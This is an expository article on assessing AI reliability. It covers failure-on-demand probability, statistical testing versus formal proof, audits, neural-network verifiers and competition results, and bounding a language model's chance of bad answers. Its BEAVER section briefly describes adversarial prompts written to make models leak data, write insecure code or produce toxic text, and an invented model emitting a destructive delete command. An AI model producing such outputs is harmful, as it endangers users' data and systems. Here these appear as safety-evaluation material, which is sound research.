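# Reliability of AI Systems: Proof, Statistical Estimation and Reproducibility Testing

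## What a reliability claim says and what can support it

The reliability of a system is the probability that it performs as required, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers have long used this idea for machinery and electronics. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines *reliability* in almost the same words, with a time interval as the amount of use. It also allows operating cycles or distance in place of time.

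The acceptable probability of failure varies widely from one use to another. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives two examples. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to have no more than a one in a thousand chance of failing each time it was needed. For aircraft flight control, the limit might be one in a billion per flight hour.

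The same question now arises for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules a programmer wrote. These include image classifiers, self-driving cars, large language models and AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim about any such system is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, so "98% reliable" is not a valid claim on its own.

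### One claim, taken apart

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which a company uses a language model to answer customers' billing questions. The model reads the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of the customer's account. It can recommend transferring the customer to a human but cannot change the account. The claim is that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations, at 95% confidence.

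The case is invented, but similar failures have been reported. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in simulated airline customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation.

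Several terms in the claim need defining before anyone can test it. The first is the demand, which is one complete occasion on which the system has to do its task. For an image classifier, a demand is one image. Here it is a whole conversation, which begins with a new dispute and ends with an answer, a handover to a human, a customer who gives up, or a limit on the number of turns. Counting single replies would give a higher reliability figure, since a customer can receive five sound replies and one wrong refund amount. Some systems run continuously and have no natural demands, so engineers usually count their failures per hour or per mile.

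A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service. Zhao counts three things as serious: materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, and telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it is not. An awkward phrase does not count. A system's specification is the full statement of what it must do, and the specification can itself be at fault. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes the intended function badly. If the billing specification does not define whether a handover to a human counts as a success, the company and its customers may well count handovers differently.

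The next step is to decide whether each conversation was a failure. Engineers call the means of deciding the oracle, which may be an expert reader, a set of automatic checks or a second language model. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, warn that oracles are usually imperfect, raising some false alarms and missing some failures. A measured failure rate therefore reflects the oracle's mistakes as well as the system's.

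The last term is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands and conditions the system meets in use. For the billing model, it would cover how often customers dispute each kind of charge, which languages they use, and what history they have with the company.

### The probability of failure on demand

These pieces combine into one number, the probability of failure on demand (PFD). It is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its intended use:

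PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all demands x

P(x) is the frequency of demand x in the operational profile. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Zhao takes the term from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics that counts only dangerous failures, but the calculation works for any class of failure.

Suppose that billing disputes come in four kinds, with invented frequencies, and that the model treats all disputes of one kind alike.

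| Kind of dispute | P(x) | F(x) | P(x) · F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Price rise after a discount ended | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund owed on a closed account | 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Charge in a foreign currency | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

The sum is 0.02, so the model fails in 2% of conversations, even though it fails on half the kinds of dispute. If more of the customers were frequent travellers, the same model would fail in a higher percentage of conversations.

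A language model can also give different answers to the same question, in which case F(x) is the probability of failure on x, between 0 and 1. A small probability of failure on a common demand can add more to the total than certain failure on a rare one. If the model mishandles one duplicate-charge dispute in a hundred, that adds 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the total rises to 2.7%, above the 2.5% in the claim.

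PFD describes a single demand, while reliability covers a stated amount of use. If demands are independent and each has failure probability p, the chance of getting through n of them without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2.5%, that is about 78% for ten conversations and 8% for a hundred. At the same rate, a company that handles a thousand disputes a day should expect about 25 serious failures daily, even though it would still just meet a claim that its PFD is at most 2.5%.

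A conventional program given the same input in the same internal state always produces the same output, so every F(x) is exactly 0 or 1. Strigini and Littlewood explain that it still has a failure probability because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive from outside the program. Either gap would be enough to call for probabilities. Littlewood adds that engineers obscure this uncertainty when they call software failures "systematic", as opposed to the "random" failures of worn hardware. The fault acts systematically, but nobody can predict when users will next run into it.

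It also follows that the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. In a 1984 study of large IBM software products, which both Littlewood and Zhao discuss, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

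### Accuracy, safety and security

Developers mostly publish accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. A test with one question from each row of the table would give the billing model an accuracy of 50%, although its customers meet a serious failure in only 2% of conversations. A test can just as easily overstate reliability. Accuracy becomes evidence about reliability when someone has shown that the questions resemble the operational profile and that the scoring matches the definition of failure, and has estimated how much uncertainty the sample leaves. Without that, as Pan and colleagues put it, average benchmark accuracy measures capability.

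Rabanser and colleagues also separate reliability from accuracy, but they define reliability differently. They split it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics meant to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is an agent's success rate on repeated runs of one task. An agent that fails a task every time therefore scores a perfect 1 on it, the same as an agent that always succeeds. The score is useful for checking whether an agent behaves erratically, but it is not a probability of failure-free operation.

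Safety is about avoiding harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that a system can be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A billing model meant to settle disputes would do little harm if it handed every customer to a human, but it would fail at its job nearly every time. Another system may fail rarely enough to count as reliable, yet one of those failures may be catastrophic. Some engineers treat safety as reliability with a narrower list of failures, which works well enough mathematically. But the list has to come from an analysis of hazards, and counting failures can't replace that analysis.

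Security is different because P(x) describes ordinary customers. An attacker deliberately looks for an x where F(x) is 1, sends it repeatedly, and changes tactics when the defences change. A failure on one conversation in a million adds almost nothing to the sum, but it may be enough for an attacker to commit a theft.

### Proof and estimate

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, distinguish two ways to support a claim about software, which they call the "perfectionist" and the "statistical" approach. The perfectionist approach is to try to show that the software has no faults of the relevant kind. The strongest tool for this is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. The statistical approach is to run the software on demands like those of real use, count the failures, and infer,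 with a stated confidence, how often it will fail on the population of such demands.

The attraction of proof shows when the amount of use is large. Let P₀ be the probability that the software is free of faults, and θ its failure probability per demand if it is not. The chance of no failure in T demands is

P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − θ)ᵀ

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, for a total of three billion trips. Even if the system fails on average only once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure across the whole fleet is about 5%. The first term stays the same however large T is, so someone with good grounds for P₀ = 90% can claim at least a 90% chance of no failure over any number of trips.

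Good grounds are hard to find, though. Proofs concern abstract objects, such as program code and a written requirement, not the physical computer in the car or what its driver wants. To estimate P₀, one would want to know how often similar proofs had missed defects, but Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting those statistics. They thought a high P₀ was plausible for very simple programs, or for a proof that rules out one specific kind of misbehaviour. They also wanted realistic testing even where the case for perfection looked strong. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test can expose a defect that severe.

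To prove the billing claim, an engineer would need a specification that defines, for every possible conversation, which replies contain materially wrong advice. A policy document in ordinary English is far too imprecise for that. The proof would then have to cover the model's reply in every one of those conversations. If it succeeded, it would show that there are no serious failures at all within the set, which is more than the claim requires. A narrower proof is more realistic. The code that fetches the account summary is a conventional program, and an engineer might prove that it never fetches the record of anyone except the customer who has logged in. This would rule out one cause of one of the three serious failures in every conversation, but it would not address wrong advice.

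An estimate requires an oracle that can judge the test conversations, but not a complete specification. The company has to freeze a version of the whole service, including the model, its standing instructions, the document search and the filters. It then draws test conversations at random from the operational profile, clears the model's context between them, and has the oracle grade each one. From the grades it computes an upper confidence bound, which a sound method places at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. The 2.5% in the claim therefore describes the service, while the 95% describes the method of testing it.

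In Zhao's illustration, the estimated rate of serious failure is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the service on this evidence because the upper bound exceeds 2.5%, even though the estimate is below it. The true rate could be above or below 2.5%, and a larger test might settle which. The result applies only to the frozen version and the assumed customers. New instructions to the model or a new group of customers can invalidate it.

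### What an audit asks

Most customers and regulators will never run such a test. They depend on the developer's figures or on an audit, which is an independent, evidence-based examination of a system against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as one in which outsiders evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its safety and security claims. The outsiders need access to non-public information for both.

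An auditor can therefore ask how reliable the system is and whether someone else can obtain the results that are supposed to show it. Suppose the billing company reports an upper bound of 2.1%. If the auditor repeats the analysis with the company's own files and gets 3%, the reported figure cannot support the claim. If the auditor also gets 2.1%, the company calculated correctly, but the figure may be wrong because the test conversations were far easier than real ones. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, puts reliability and reproducibility under one heading, separate from accuracy, general safety and security. *Reliability and reproducibility*, guidance from the European project PANELFIT, gives a practical reason for pairing them: to find out why a system produced a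 faulty result, investigators need to be able to reproduce it.

Three similar words describe what it means to get a result again:

- Repeatability is getting the same result when the same system runs again under the same conditions.
- Reproducibility is getting the same result when an independent team uses the developer's model, data, code or description.
- Replicability is reaching a consistent finding with new data or an independently built implementation.

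The meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" vary, so it helps to check what an author means. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines them much as above, with "reproducibility" for work that reuses the original data and code and "replicability" for work that collects new data. It adds that some disciplines use the words in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, used to have the two words the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them, so a "replicated" badge issued in April 2020 certifies what a "reproduced" badge certifies now. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "reproducibility" for the agreement between a model's answers to reworded versions of one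 question. That is closer to robustness, meaning behaviour that stays correct under changes that should not matter.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) set out to repeat published studies of commercial language models and found that the work fitted neither of ACM's categories. The models had changed since the original studies, so the later team neither had the same system nor had built an independent one.

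## How properties of a neural network are proved

To prove something about a neural network, a developer must specify the network with all its fitted parameters, a set of inputs, and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then searches the set for an input whose output lacks the property. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the property is proved. If it finds one, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. The verifier may also run out of time, in which case the property is neither proved nor disproved.

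For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. The developer picks one image, lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to a small amount, and requires the same label for every image that can result. Testing can't prove this property because there are too many images to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and even if each can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images.

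### Bounding and splitting

A network small enough to verify by hand shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

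The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of possible inputs and computes the range of values at each layer in turn. When x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The intervals don't record how h₁ and h₂ both depend on x, so the calculation allows both to equal 1 at once, even though h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0.

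The verifier can fix this by splitting the input range at x = 0.5. On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ is 0, h₂ is at most 1, and y is at most 1. On the right half, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed x, so the property holds. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for each piece, discards the pieces where the bounds settle whether the property holds, and splits the rest again.

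If the developer had asked for y to stay at or below 0.9, splitting could not have produced a proof, because x = 0 gives y = 1. Many verifiers run a quick search for such counterexamples before they begin to split.

Better bounds can reduce the splitting. In linear bound propagation, the verifier carries a straight line in x through the network instead of an interval. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 for z gives h₁ ≤ x, and substituting 1 − 2x gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. This works so well here because the network is tiny. In a deep network the lines also become loose, and the verifier has to combine them with splitting.

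### Why the cost can explode

Besides cutting the input range, a verifier can split on the hidden units. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving 0. Once the verifier fixes the mode of every unit, the whole network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Cutting the input range has the same problem, since halving each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ pieces, which is manageable for five inputs but infeasible for an image.

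A better algorithm can usually avoid most of these cases, but probably not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly on every instance. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, some ReLUs compute whether every condition of the puzzle holds, and others rule out inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

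NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex, an algorithm by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It lets a unit's output temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs the violations as it searches. It splits a unit into its two modes only when necessary, and in practice it could ignore many units altogether.

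Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Each takes in the speeds and courses of the aircraft and an intruder, and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved, for instance, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. These are unusually good properties to prove because they cover whole regions of the airspace, not just the neighbourhood of one recorded encounter.

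### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track had 24 groups of tasks in 2026, up from 16 in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew.

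α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 tasks solved. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it.

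Some of the original runs on the aircraft networks took days, and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks with a time limit of under two minutes per task. In 47 of the tasks, the answer is a counterexample, which shows that the network breaks the property.

The overall share depends heavily on which tasks people submitted. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, come from one group of very small sentence classifiers, and the winner solved every one. Without that group its share falls to 90.9%. Results for six groups vary much more:

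| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

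A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The competition's winner solved all 18 tasks on VGGNet16, the largest network, but left 77 unsolved on vision transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks let only one pixel change, while the transformer tasks excluded any that a simple method could prove. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and three attention heads, far fewer than any current language model.

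The share of all test images for which a proof succeeds is more informative for a user. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one group of tasks, measured this share for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. The verifier could prove that 66.0% of the test images keep their correct label when every pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. It timed out on 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Robustness to larger changes came with considerably lower accuracy. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% of the original images correctly, and the proofs for that range covered 35.5%.

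### Mistakes by the verifier

A verifier can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. The competition's organisers can identify one if another tool finds a valid counterexample or if they already know the answer. Two groups of tasks are meant to catch false proofs. One consists of logic puzzles with known solutions, rewritten as networks, and the other contains counterexamples hidden where the usual searches miss them. The organisers marked one of the winner's answers in the second group as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect answers across the main track.

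In the vision transformer group, ACT, a tool that came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. No tool produced a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full points. But the people who proposed the group had already removed most of the images with counterexamples, and they warn that the group may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Its extra proofs may be correct, but its score is weak evidence that they are.

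Another entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when a wide search of the inputs finds no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", which makes them closer to testing than to proof. An auditor who receives a list of "verified" properties therefore needs to know which tool produced it and how. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

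### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proof for the small network used ordinary arithmetic on real numbers. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which differs between chips and software libraries.

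Many verification algorithms assume real arithmetic, so their proofs apply to an idealised network rather than the one that runs. This matters when rounding error could exceed the margin between the output and the limit. If the largest output over the real numbers is 1.4, the limit is 1.5, and rounding can't shift the output by more than 0.01, the property also holds on the computer. With a largest output of 1.4999999, rounding may push it over the limit. The verifier also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds can be slightly wrong unless its developers made it round them outwards or otherwise allow for the error. PyRAT, third in the competition, offers this floating-point soundness when it runs on ordinary processors.

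The competition used to deal with rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly. As a result, two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. In the small network, for example, y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. One tool could correctly prove this property, but a small tolerance on the input would let another submit x = 1.00005, where y is 1.0001, as a counterexample.

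Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated set. The organisers then run the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools aren't penalised. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since a different program or processor might change the result in a borderline case.

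### Proofs about a language model's answers

The networks discussed so far give one output for each input. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. A useful proof therefore bounds F(x), the probability that the model fails on a given prompt x.

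*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that checks a language model's possible answers against a property, one prompt at a time. The verifier can calculate the exact probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. It builds a tree of possible answers. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When an answer is complete, an oracle checks whether it satisfies the property.

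Suppose that after some time the completed answers that satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.90, those that violate it have 0.04, and the answers BEAVER has not yet resolved have the remaining 0.06. The probability of a satisfactory answer is then between 0.90, if all the unresolved answers violate the property, and 0.96, if none do, so F(x) lies between 0.04 and 0.10. These bounds have no sampling error and are valid whenever the user stops.

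Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the search with an invented model that answers a request to list the files in a folder. The oracle rejects any command that deletes files, changes permissions or touches the password file. The model begins with the listing command with probability 0.60, so BEAVER explores that branch first. BEAVER later reaches a command that would delete everyone's home folder, which has probability 0.09. It stops after eight runs of the model, when no unresolved branch has a probability above the preset tolerance of 0.08. The bounds are then 0.58 and 0.91, and the gap of 0.33 is the combined probability of many small unresolved branches. No verifier that extends one unfinished answer per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs than one that always takes the most probable branch first.

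The study tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: revealing an e-mail address from the leaked Enron archive, writing insecure code, and producing toxic text. For each kind, it drew 300 prompts that combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. A prompt was classed as safe if the probability of a satisfactory answer was certain to be at least 90%, risky if it was certain to be below 90%, and open if the bounds left both possible.

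| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on another. Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky prompts on toxicity but was in the middle of the group on code. On the privacy task, where answers are short, about half the prompts were risky for each of the five models.

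BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity as a verifier based on sampling, with less than a quarter of the computation. That verifier draws answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it has seen, so it makes slow progress when a model can phrase a toxic reply in thousands of ways. Most people who sample would instead count the bad answers. On an average toxicity prompt, at most 32% of Gemma's probability went to acceptable answers, and a few dozen samples would be enough to show, with high confidence, that such a figure is below 90%. BEAVER's advantage over counting is that its bounds hold with certainty.

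The method is also limited to short answers. Wadhwa and colleagues stopped the privacy answers at 16 tokens and the others at 32, roughly a sentence or two, because the number of possible answers grows quickly with length. Even so, between 40% and 54% of the code prompts stayed open. A finer tolerance settles more of them but requires many more model runs. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the open code prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of runs per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100.

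Each bound applies to one set of weights, one way of picking tokens and one oracle. The code oracle, for example, looks for patterns associated with insecure code, so BEAVER bounds the chance that the output matches a pattern. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it if they can reach the model only through a service that hides those probabilities. The floating-point problem also occurs here in a mild form. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated an experiment with larger limits, the results for up to two prompts per category changed, partly because the served model's probabilities varied slightly from run to run.

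### From one prompt to many

A bound on F(x) applies to one prompt x, whereas the probability of failure on demand averages over all the prompts that users send. To extend their results beyond single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger population, count the ones that BEAVER proved risky, and compute a confidence bound for the whole population. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for every one of the five models. The 95% applies only to the step from the sample to the population, because the result for each sampled prompt is proved. That population consists entirely of prompts written to cause trouble, so the 42% is not a failure rate for ordinary users.

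Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this chain must also be sampled because it is far too long for BEAVER to explore. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts and bounded the answer separately after each chain. With one of the two models tested, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Bounding F(x) for such a prompt would require averaging over chains, and that average can only be estimated.

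### Randomized smoothing

A certificate for an image classifier can also rest on sampling. In randomized smoothing, the developer stops using the classifier directly. The new, "smoothed" classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. In the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method in 2019, the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every image within a distance

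R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody knows p exactly for a large network, so the developer has to estimate it. Suppose that σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that 870 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". The lower confidence bound for p, at 99.9% confidence, is then about 0.83, which gives a radius of about 0.24. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of this size could move every value by about one step out of 255, or a single value by about 61 steps.

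The certificate can be wrong if the 1,000 copies were unusually favourable, but the developer has limited the chance of this to 0.1%. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore class the method among those with probabilistic guarantees. The method scales well because it only runs the network, without analysing its internal workings. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original because every prediction takes many runs, and may be less accurate because it works from noisy images.

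### Proving accuracy across a whole distribution

Local robustness concerns inputs close to one image, and BEAVER concerns one prompt, whereas reliability concerns performance over a distribution of demands. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on this kind of performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. All 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are equally likely, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

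With so few inputs, the simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations for a trivial task, and that number is multiplied by 64 with each additional number in the list. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. These models weight all four numbers, giving much more weight to larger ones, and copy the number with the most weight. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

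Knowing how the model works makes it possible to check the part that chooses a number separately from the part that copies it. The proof then has to cover only lists with at most three different numbers and can use the worst case for their order. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. An even shorter proof takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

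The same figures look less impressive as failure rates. The models fail on 0.08% of inputs. The 34-million-operation proof shows that they fail on at most 4.7%, nearly sixty times the true rate, and the shortest of the three proofs gives an upper bound of almost 30%. The proofs are all correct, but a user who needed to guarantee a failure rate below 1% would have to run every input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this kind of proof mainly as a way to test explanations of how a model works. A good explanation should give a tighter bound with a shorter proof. For reliability, the problem is whatever the explanation leaves out. A trained network contains many small effects that look like noise, and in normal operation they mostly cancel or do nothing. But unless someone knows how these effects combine, the proof has to allow for the most harmful combination, and the resulting error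 grows with each component they pass through. Gross and colleagues found in single-layer models that this error can make a bound worthless even when the noise itself is small.

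## Why these proofs do not prove a whole system reliable

Researchers have proved that small networks keep their outputs within limits for every input in a given region, and have bounded the chance that a language model gives a bad answer to one prompt. To prove a whole system reliable, they would also have to state exactly what it must do, cover the inputs it will meet in use, connect its outputs to what happens in the world, and finish the proof with an acceptable amount of time and computation.

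### Specifying a correct medical answer

Suppose a language model answers patients' written questions, and its developer wants to prove that every answer is correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sketches a specification for a similar system, which should diagnose diseases precisely from the patient's symptoms, explain their causes, and recommend effective treatment. A person would understand the job from this description, but a verifier needs a formula that is either true or false for every possible question-answer pair.

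The developer can't fairly require the answer to name the disease that the patient has, because no model could always do that from the message alone. Two patients can send the same message, "my chest has hurt since this morning", when one is having a heart attack and the other has strained a muscle, and whichever disease the model names will be wrong for one of them. It would be fairer to require an answer that is reasonable given what the patient wrote. But to define "reasonable" exactly, the developer would need the probability of each disease given each possible message and a measure of how serious each kind of mistake is, and nobody has a complete table of either.

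Narrow rules are easier to write. For example, a rule could require any answer to a message containing "chest pain" to include advice to call an ambulance. A program can check this, but the rule does not cover a patient who writes "it feels like someone is sitting on me". An answer that gives the advice and then calls it unnecessary would pass. So would a model that tells everyone to call an ambulance, whatever they ask.

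The developer could instead let a panel of doctors judge the answers. A panel can serve as the oracle in a test, but a verifier can't compute how the doctors would judge answers they have never seen. If the developer trains a second network to imitate the panel, a proof becomes possible in principle, but it would show only that the second network rates the first network's answers as acceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues find the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. They also warn against using an easily measured substitute for harm, because it may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching once a system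 optimises for the substitute.

This obstacle is much smaller for some other tasks. An engineer can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials.

### From known inputs to new ones

Proofs of local robustness do not need a full specification because they start from an image that a person has already labelled. In use, the system receives new images, and even a second photograph of the same object, taken a moment later, will usually differ from the first by far more than the proof covers.

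The developer can run the verifier again on each new image, but nobody has labelled that image. The proof would show that the network gives the same label to all close variants, but that label could be wrong for all of them. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust in this sense, even though it mislabels every image that doesn't show a cat.

The share of test images with a proof still helps estimate the share among new images. The two should be similar if the test images are a random sample of the images the network will process. This inference is statistical, however, and it fails if the network is used on different kinds of images.

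The proofs about the aircraft networks don't have this gap, because each covers a whole region of positions, speeds and courses. These proofs were feasible because five numbers describe the situation and an engineer could say which advice would be wrong in each region. Nobody has a comparable description of all the messages that patients might send.

### The unproved model of the world

Even the aircraft proofs cover only the advice. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, the controls and the other pilot. Proving anything about outcomes requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of what follows from each output.

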